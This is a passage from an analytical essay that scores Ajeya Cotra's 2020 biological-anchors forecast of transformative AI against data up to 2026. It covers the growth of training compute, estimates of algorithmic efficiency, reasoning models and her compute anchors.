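Neither Cotra nor Davidson gave run length its own term. Astral Codex Ten says they ignored it, probably as a reasonable simplification. Cotra's model, at least, already includes longer runs as higher spending, because she forecast the cost of the run, and renting the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much. Run length needs a separate term only when spending means the purchase of chips and data centres, as in Crox's comparison. Multiplying the cost of a run by FLOP per dollar and then by run length counts the extra months twice.

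Epoch's own trends are consistent without that extra term. Training costs have grown 3.5x a year and training compute 5x, so FLOP per dollar must have grown about 1.4x a year, in line with the chip data.

Run length matters more for the future, because it cannot keep growing at this rate. A developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so beyond a certain length it is better to wait than to start early and train for longer. Epoch puts that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, unless developers compensated by using more chips at once, in larger data centres or across several.

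### The largest runs from 2020 to 2026

Cotra's forecasts of spending and price together imply the size of the largest training run each year. She started from AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and expected 4 × 10²⁶ in 2025, or growth of about 5.3x a year. After 2025, her assumptions imply growth of only 1.9x a year. The table uses her spending guesses for 2020, 2021 and 2025, with steady growth in spending from 2021 to 2025.

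| Year | Cotra's 2020 inputs (FLOP) | With the corrected price | Largest run with a usable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) |
| 2021 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁶ | |
| 2022 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) |
| 2023 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ | |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁶ (GPT-4.5) |
| 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| 2026 | 7 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁷ | Roughly 10²⁷ (GPT-6 Astra) |

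Cotra's original forecast of training compute is accurate from 2022 on. Her forecast for 2025, made five years ahead, was within about 25% of the best estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. This was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. Grok 4 cost about half of what she expected the largest run to cost, but each dollar bought about two and a half times as much computation as she expected. The 2022 correction fixed a real error in the price but made the forecast of training compute worse, because it removed only one of the two errors.

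The last row is much less certain than the others because OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. 吕 (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the model was OpenAI's largest training project so far and that the first stage of training used more than 100,000 chips at the company's Texas data centre. If those were Blackwell chips, which can each perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100 days of training at 40% utilisation would come to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Other plausible training lengths and utilisation rates give between 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

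**Has growth continued?** In the November 2026 edition of its dashboard, Epoch AI still estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), a total increase of about 10,000 times. The record runs in the table grew a little more slowly, at about 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. If the record had kept growing at 5x a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, two to eight times the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Growth in the largest known run has therefore probably slowed since mid-2025, although Google, Anthropic or xAI may have completed a larger run without disclosing it. One slow year would barely change Epoch's estimate, which is fitted to six years of data.

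Astral Codex Ten's comparison uses a lower figure of 3.6x a year for growth in physical compute, which Crox based on Epoch's data and on projections for the next few years. The 10.7x growth in effective compute quoted earlier depends on that figure, and would be about 15x if physical compute grew 5x a year.

Each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times the training compute of its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. OpenAI instead used less than it had for GPT-4.5, because it was concentrating on the later stages of training. Epoch AI thinks competition also mattered, because applying the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken time and experiments that OpenAI could not spare. With Astra, OpenAI returned to larger runs, as Epoch had expected.

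The dip extended beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. A few developers trained much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which did not clearly beat its rivals. Cotra's model tracks the largest training run anyone can afford, but for a while the largest runs were not producing the best models.

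Leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, the size of the model and its dataset, or the model's performance. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes a "low-precision" estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵ for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, based on its benchmark scores. Such estimates are a weak basis for measuring growth in compute, because they overstate the compute used by models that score well thanks to better algorithms.

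Missing figures can also make it hard to tell which model passed a threshold first. Epoch AI named xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its database with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP, but GPT-4.5 probably passed that level several months earlier. It is also unclear whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data. These problems have a limited effect on the forecast, because with training compute growing 5x a year, a threefold error shifts the date by only eight months.

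### Power, chips and money

The hardware for a much larger run already exists. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch's dashboard. Running all of it for 100 days at one-third utilisation would provide about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than eight times the computation used to train Grok 4. During that time, the developer could not use the site for anything else, including experiments and serving customers.

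Growth in training compute of 5x a year will be hard to sustain. Epoch's study of more than 500 AI supercomputers found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5x a year between 2019 and 2025, half the rate of training compute. Developers made up some of the difference by training for longer, but they cannot extend runs indefinitely. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023.

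New gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build. Epoch expects none to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to a collection of its posts titled *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. It expects a return to trend by early 2028, partly because Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. By then, growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would require a training run of nearly 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Hyperion could deliver that only if Meta devoted the whole site to a single run for nine months, the longest that Epoch thinks makes economic sense.

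The leading developers are still adding capacity quickly. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. With better chips, that would give them about four times as much computing capacity as a year earlier. OpenAI is planning internally for more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. If the supercomputer trends continue, the largest single machine in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch expects the main trends to hold until 2030 but warns that developers could run short of good training data before they run short of chips.

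Cotra's original inputs give about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest training run in 2030. If training compute grows from Grok 4's level at only 2.5x a year, as the leading supercomputers have, it will reach about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the start of 2030. At 5x a year, it would reach 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 80 times her figure.

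## Algorithmic efficiency

Cotra's forecast of training compute for 2025 came close to what xAI used for Grok 4. Her forecast of algorithmic efficiency, the other factor in effective compute, was much further off. She assumed that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would halve every two to three years, which means efficiency grows about 1.3x a year. Most later estimates for language models are several times a year. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she admitted to doing "very little research" on this input and said she had given it less time than any other part of the model.

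### How Cotra chose the rate

Her main source was Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The two OpenAI researchers took as their target the score on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. They retrained well-known later networks from open-source code, stopped each one when it matched that score, and counted the FLOP used. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet. It needed 1/22 as many passes through the training images and half the FLOP per pass. Over the whole period, the compute needed halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7x a year.

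Cotra had little other evidence. Hernandez and Brown also showed that, on fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a class of planning problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) had found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. Cotra did not examine that study in detail, partly because most of it predated deep learning. She relied on Christiano's reading of it, a halving every 13 to 36 months.

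She then lengthened the halving time. Researchers working on ImageNet could measure their progress directly and tune their methods to the test, but nobody has trained a transformative model, so any savings have to come from methods developed for other tasks. She also thought a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control before its total cost halved. She settled on two years for the hypotheses with the largest compute requirements and three to three and a half years for the others.

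If compute requirements halve every two and a half years, efficiency improves 16-fold in a decade. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, another forecast that started from the 16-month figure, adjusted it toward faster progress instead. Simple extrapolation gave an improvement of about 160x by 2030, and the forecast's author guessed 100–1,000x but later became less confident.

Cotra acknowledged that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers would prefer to shorten the halving time. Hernandez and Brown had given them reasons to. Their paper included several other comparisons:

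| Task | Reduction in training compute | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labelling, AlexNet level | 44x | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Image labelling, ResNet-50 level (harder) | 10x | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation | 61x | 3 years | 6 months |
| Go | 8x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | 5x | 2 months | 25 days |

The two game results each came from a single research group over a short period, and Hernandez and Brown warned against treating them like the others. But translation was the task closest to the language models that have since driven the field, and progress there was more than twice as fast as on images. Hernandez and Brown also thought their method missed the largest gains, because when a system does something for the first time, nobody measures how much compute the previous generation of methods would have needed. They guessed that scaling up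 an older game-playing algorithm to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more.

Cotra's reasons for caution were sensible, but her main source leaned the other way, and she assumed a single path for algorithmic efficiency when she needed a wide range. At least two readers noticed the weakness before later data made it obvious. According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Nostalgebraist noted that the forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster, and argued that fixing such inputs at single values made the model overconfident.

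### Davidson's version

In Davidson's 2023 model, algorithmic efficiency depends on cumulative research effort rather than following a fixed curve. The strength of this relationship is called the returns to research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines the returns as r if doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. Davidson set r at 1.25, so each doubling of cumulative effort makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient.

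In Davidson's model, algorithms improve faster when companies hire more researchers or when AI does some of the research. Until then, the model gives a rate much like Cotra's. Crox's comparison puts both forecasts at around 30% a year. With returns of 1.25, that rate corresponds to research effort growing by about 23% a year. Davidson, like Cotra, argued that benchmarks would overstate progress on the tasks that matter.

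With the same returns, algorithmic efficiency would have grown 3x a year only if cumulative research effort had grown 2.4x a year. So either research effort grew far faster than Davidson assumed, or each unit of it achieved more, or much of the gain came from something else. The last explanation now looks quite likely to be part of the answer.

### Estimates for language models

The estimate that most later comparisons use comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 200 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, on standard tests of predicting the next piece of text. They began with an established formula for a model's prediction error:

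L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and the other symbols are constants. The error falls as N or D grows. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

They then assumed that better algorithms act like a larger model or more text. A model published a year later would behave as though its N and D were each larger by some fixed percentage, and they estimated the percentages from the data. If effective N and effective D each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

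Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of close to 3x a year. They tried around 90 versions of their statistical model and published a combined median of 7.5 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The slow end of that interval is close to the fastest halving time Cotra assumed. Continued from 2014 to 2023, the median implies a 22,000-fold gain, but they observed no gain even half that large in their data.

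*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the figure with two others that seem to support it, about 4x a year from Amodei and about 3x from a separate group. This support is limited because Amodei's number is an informal guess and the other group derived theirs from the prices of open models.

The statistical method also has a serious weakness, because it assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. The companies with the most compute may well have the best algorithms too. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, showed that this assumption could bias the result heavily in either direction. Anson Ho, a joint first author of the original paper, accepts in the Epoch AI essay that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than he and his colleagues estimated, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

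Ho nonetheless thinks progress is now faster than 3x a year. His best guess is about 10x, including the later stages of training, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, though he says the guess might change from one day to the next. He also makes a comparison that needs little statistics. gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 and scored far better on a broad test of knowledge. That is a gain of 2–5x a year, depending on how one converts the scores.

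### Gains that grow with scale

A multiplier such as 3x a year suggests that researchers keep finding improvements and that each one helps every model by the same proportion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than 2x. All of them together, including the replacement of the older type of network described below, cut it by 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x obtained by multiplying the separate results.

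That leaves most of the 22,000x unexplained. The researchers found a likely explanation by training models of different sizes. Before 2017, the standard network for language was the LSTM, which reads text one step at a time. The transformer, which Google introduced that year, processes a whole passage at once. In the experiments, its efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from about 8x for a modest level of performance to 29x for a better one. Extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, the advantage reaches the hundreds.

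| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352x |
| A better balance between model size and training text | 3.7x |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6x |
| Total | 3,360x |

The second row refers to a correction that DeepMind published in 2022. An earlier rule from OpenAI had led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on, and the resulting inefficiency grows with the training budget. The top two rows account for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The total gain is equivalent to 2.1x a year.

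On this account, much of what looks like steady invention came from spending more on a few inventions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a related model, in which investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress. If that is right, any slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, and Cotra's separate curves for the two would be misleading.

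The rate also depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency advantage of a series of ever larger models of this kind grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary transformers.

This matters for scoring Cotra's forecast because her base year was 2020, when the leading language models were already transformers and the 352x gain had already been made. Based on the table, a developer in 2023 had gained at least the 3.7x from better balance since 2020, and at most about 10x if every smaller improvement also arrived after 2020. That is 1.5x to 2.1x a year over three years. Cotra's rate would have given 2.3x in total, so by this measure her forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.6 to 4.

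The largest LSTM runs, however, used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends a trend line across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and a small error in the slope would change the estimate a lot. The experiments also left out improvements in data and everything developers do after initial training.

### Better data

The omitted factors may account for much of the recent progress. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress compute does not explain comes from better training data, so calling it "algorithmic progress" is misleading. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages. They now filter the data heavily, choose the mixture carefully, and add text that other models have generated for training.

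Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effects of training text and training recipes separately. They took published recipes for building language models and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since prediction error is not comparable between models trained on different text. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

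Making both changes together gave only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. This is the lowest of the recent estimates and not much above Cotra's figure. Patel and Han list reasons to think it too low for frontier models. Several newer techniques mainly keep very large runs stable, a benefit that does not show up in small runs, and the experiment included neither synthetic text nor data bought from experts. They also give a reason to think the estimate too high, which is that careful filtering probably helps small models most, because large models have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

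Savings from data and from algorithms count equally in Cotra's calculation, as long as the training run needs fewer FLOP. But the source of the savings affects how long the trend can last. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same web scrape, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering a fixed stock of text.

### Matching an old model and building a better one

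The highest estimates come from measuring how much less training compute developers need to match a capability that already exists. For each level on an index of AI capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the lines gives about 60x a year, which means the compute required halves every two months. The median line gives 16x, according to Epoch AI, so the choice of average alone changes the estimate almost fourfold.

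Few models qualify for each trend line, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

Developers can also be expected to match existing capabilities faster than they reach new ones, because they can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance for 3% of its training compute. Distillation requires the larger model to exist already. Cotra was asking about the first transformative model, which will have no equally capable model to learn from, so a rate of efficiency improvement that includes distillation overstates the saving in compute she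 needed to estimate.

In practice, nobody can directly measure the quantity in Cotra's model. Someone would have to scale up the algorithms of 2020 until they matched the best model of 2026, then record how much compute that took. Developers have no reason to do this and often could not afford to. As substitutes, researchers can measure how much less compute is now needed to reach older levels of performance, or extrapolate from small experiments.

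In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains her mistake more simply. He says that measured progress varies by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones, and that reaching AlexNet's level was easy. The 2020 data support this only in part. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to reach the harder ResNet-50 level halved every 17 months, nearly the same rate as the 16 months for AlexNet's level. Progress did vary by field, with translation improving much faster than image labelling. Estimates also varied with the method used. Ho and colleagues cite a later statistical study of image classifiers that found the compute needed halved every nine months.

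Cotra's worry about narrow benchmarks also still applies. Developers train towards popular tests, so a model that matches an older one on a test may still be worse at real work. Anson Ho does not know how much this should lower the estimates, but he thinks only slightly, because much of the models' improvement carries over to other tasks.

### Reasoning models and inference compute

In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely used "reasoning model". The company further trained an existing language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding chains of written reasoning that led to correct answers. As a result, o1 works through a problem at length before it replies. The extra training improves its performance, and so does letting it think for longer, which uses more compute every time it runs.

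Cotra's model has no term for that second route, in which a user gets more capability after training by using more inference compute.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) tried to express the change in Cotra's units. It fitted a curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their training compute, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, the likely basis for o1, would have needed to match o1's score. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, the estimate was nine times its actual training compute. Other models and tests gave estimates from 1x to 100x, centred on about 10x, although the reasoning training itself had probably added less than 20% to training compute.

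A comparison of two Claude models suggested that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, roughly 3x each. The longer thinking also made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer, so part of the measured "efficiency" is a cost shifted from the developer's training budget to the user. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* similarly argues that training compute used to be a good proxy for the total cost of a capability, but that reasoning models have weakened the connection.

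Progress did speed up around this time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its index of many combined benchmarks rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, also began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

Yudkowsky had predicted that some change of method would make calculations like Cotra's irrelevant. Alexander does not think reasoning models are that change. In Astral Codex Ten, he calls 2024 one of only two "kinks" in the history of AI, but considers it probably too small to matter in a forecast that covers twelve orders of magnitude. He thinks the scaling laws have mostly held and that researchers can still describe progress as a multiple of compute.

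Yudkowsky's defenders on the forum LessWrong disagree. They concede that reasoning models are a smaller change than the transformer was. But GPT-5 was a large advance on GPT-4 with probably no more than about ten times the training compute, instead of the usual hundred. They argue that if developers can make a generation's progress with less compute than it used to take, the relationship between training compute and progress that Cotra relied on has changed. Others in the discussion reply that this approach soon becomes expensive. They say that hiring a person is cheaper once a model has to think for long enough, and that reinforcement learning needs far more compute than ordinary training for a comparable gain.

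Alexander is right that the change fits into Cotra's framework, at least roughly, since a tenfold gain is one order of magnitude of effective compute, but he gives too little weight to its size. At her assumed rate, algorithms would have needed more than eight years to produce a tenfold gain, and this one arrived with a single generation of models. The half that came from training alone would have taken four years. His critics have a better case on how the gain varied across tasks than on its size. A single multiplier for all tasks describes the gain badly, because reasoning helped enormously in mathematics and hardly at all on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, including one for guessing where a photograph was taken.

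### The size of the error

The table compares each measure with the middle of Cotra's range, a halving every two and a half years. The last column compares growth in orders of magnitude per year.

| Measure | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold gain | Speed relative to Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 forecast | 1.3x | 8.3 years | 1 |
| Small models, data and recipe together (Patel and Han) | 1.6x | 5 years | 1.6 times |
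| Matching AlexNet (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7x | 4.4 years | 1.9 times |
| A few innovations, from a 2020 transformer (based on Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5–2.1x | 3–5 years | 1.6–2.7 times |
| The same, from an LSTM (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1x | 3.1 years | 2.7 times |
| Language models, initial training (Ho and colleagues) | 3x | 2.1 years | 4 times |
| All stages of training, best guess (Epoch AI) | 10x | 1 year | 8 times |
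| Matching recent models (MIRI) | 60x | 7 months | 15 times |

Every measured rate is faster than her forecast. The lower estimates leave out most of what developers have done since 2023, and the highest measures something different from what she forecast, so the most useful range for her model is probably 2x to 10x a year. Her rate gives a gain of about 5x between 2020 and 2026. The true gain would be 16 times larger at 2.1x a year, and about 140 times larger at 3x, the figure Crox used. At 10x it would be nearly 200,000 times larger, but that guess describes recent progress, and few people would apply it to all six years.

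## How much computation transformative AI was thought to need

Spending, chip prices and algorithms determine how fast effective compute grows. Cotra's dates also depend on how much compute it takes to train a transformative model, and uncertainty about this requirement accounts for almost all their spread. Nobody will know the requirement until somebody trains such a model. But Cotra based her estimate on assumptions about the model's size, the data it needs and the feedback it learns from, and six years of progress provide evidence about several of them.

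### From the brain to a model

Cotra took her figure for the brain from her colleague Carlsmith, whose 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He relied most on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. These estimates ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He gave less weight to scaling up from parts that machines can already imitate, such as the retina. He derived an upper bound from the brain's energy budget and physical limits on computing.

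Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. Ten of Nvidia's V100 chips, which together cost about $100,000 in 2020, could run at 10¹⁵. He warned that his calculations were rough, that he was not a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. He was also estimating an amount that would suffice, and the minimum could be much lower because the brain's way of doing a task may not be the one that needs the least computation.

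Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, to allow for the less sophisticated designs of 2020. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. Epoch AI explains that this amount of data is about three or four words for a language model.

She then estimated the number of parameters. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. She thought processing 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would be enough, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Together these ranges imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses, or connections between neurons, in a human brain.

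### The training formula

For the three anchors she trusted most, Cotra calculated the compute requirement as

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ.

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, here 10¹⁶ FLOP.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds.
- P is the number of parameters, here 3 × 10¹⁴.
- K and α describe how the amount of data grows with the size of the model, so K × Pᵅ is the number of data points. In a worked example, she used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

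The effective horizon length is the subjective time a model must work through to produce one useful data point, meaning enough experience to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is a fraction of a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for learning to run a company.

With these values, K × Pᵅ is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter. If each takes 32 subjective seconds, training needs

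10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP.

If each takes a subjective year (about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds), training needs 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, a million times more. Cotra's published medians for these two cases are 10³¹ and 10³⁸, which differ from the simple products because she combined whole probability distributions instead of single values.

She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She began her argument for a long horizon by noting that models learn far less efficiently than people. AlphaStar had played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while a human professional trains for a few years. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a human, so developers would have to train it to learn. Evolution had selected animals for that ability over generations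 lasting months or years, and training might need feedback over similar periods.

But she described several ways to shorten the horizon. Instead of waiting for results, people could reward actions that usually lead to good ones. A model could learn short steps of reasoning, chain them together to solve a long problem, and then learn to imitate the outcome. Skills learned on short problems might also carry over to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do.

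To see how much this mattered, she tried a simple model in which a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to skills ten times as long, and so on. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%.

### The six anchors

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
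| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
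| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised the median a thousandfold, partly because models need much more data than people do. For example, a human would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. She also reduced the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford, which moved the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

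The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes, not through all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact. She found the anchor more plausible as a guide to how much of a model's training would need long horizons.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor's brain performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second, like that of a nematode, a tiny worm. With 10²¹ such creatures alive at any time for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. She saw little reason to think that transformative AI would need more than this. By her figures, training AlphaStar took less computation than all these animals' brains together perform in one second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

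In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that the strange anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out and leave the estimate near the most plausible one, a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days. The weights support his claim about the median, since the three anchors with lower compute estimates than the medium-horizon anchor have a combined weight of 35%, as do the three rows after it in the table. The median of the whole distribution is therefore close to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

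The low anchors supply most of the probability of early dates, the dates that mattered most to Open Philanthropy. Dropping the anchors at both ends would barely move the median, but it would sharply lower the chance of transformative AI by the early 2030s. The spread of probability also depends on the weights Cotra gave the anchors, which she chose by judgment. If effective compute passed the lifetime and short-horizon anchors without producing transformative AI, the median of the remaining probability would move to near the top of the medium-horizon range.

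The choice of horizon can account for more than half of the twelve orders of magnitude that the forecast spans, though Alexander also thinks it makes little difference over that range. The short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. Effective compute would take almost 18 years to grow that much at Cotra's 2.5x a year, and nearly seven years even at 10.7x.

### Where effective compute stands now

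The table shows where GPT-6 Astra falls on this scale. Its figures are based on the rough estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP for the model's training compute and on several of the rates from the previous section, applied over six years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Total gain since 2020 | Effective compute (FLOP) | Position among the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (Cotra) | 5x | 5 × 10²⁷ | Just below lifetime |
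| 2.1x | 86x | 9 × 10²⁸ | Above lifetime |
| 3x | 730x | 7 × 10²⁹ | 14 times below short horizon |
| 10x | 1,000,000x | 10³³ | Above short horizon, just below genome |

A rate of 3x a year puts today's effective compute between the lifetime and short-horizon medians. Growth of 10.7x a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP gives nearly the same result. With Cotra's original inputs, effective compute would reach today's level around the end of 2031, when her model gave about a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable. On her estimates, it is therefore unsurprising that transformative AI has not yet arrived. Its absence is some evidence against the lifetime anchor, which she already doubted, but little evidence about the higher ones.

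### Testing the assumptions about size and data

DeepMind's 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla, raised α from about 0.8 to about 1, which means that training data should grow in proportion to model size, at roughly 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter. A reader commenting on Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that the earlier scaling laws had made the number of parameters look like the best predictor of a model's abilities, whereas Chinchilla showed that the amount of data mattered too.

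For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the Chinchilla rule gives 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, nine times as many as Cotra's formula does. On its own, this correction would raise the computation required under the three neural network anchors by almost an order of magnitude.

However, the model itself may not need to be so large. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, but training compute limits how large they can be. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with P parameters and 20 tokens per parameter needs about 120 × P² FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP corresponds to about 3 × 10¹² parameters, a hundredth of Cotra's figure. The number of parameters in use at any moment is probably lower still, because developers often train smaller models on more text or use mixture-of-experts designs.

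A model of that size performs about 6 × 10¹² FLOP per token. At five tokens per subjective second, it uses 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second, about 300 times less than Cotra assumed and 30 times less than Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. This is still within the range Carlsmith found plausible. Nobody knows whether a transformative model could be this small, but what such models can already do makes 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters seem like an overestimate.

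There is less evidence on the horizon term. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* discusses reinforcement learning experiments that partly support Cotra's approach. The compute requirement followed a power law in model size, with an exponent similar to that for other kinds of training, and the amount of data needed varied widely between tasks. But in a simple test on labelling handwritten digits, the data requirement was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. Cotra's formula multiplies the whole data requirement by H, so it may overstate the computation needed for long horizons.

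### The METR time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR estimates it by testing models on a large set of tasks, mostly in software.

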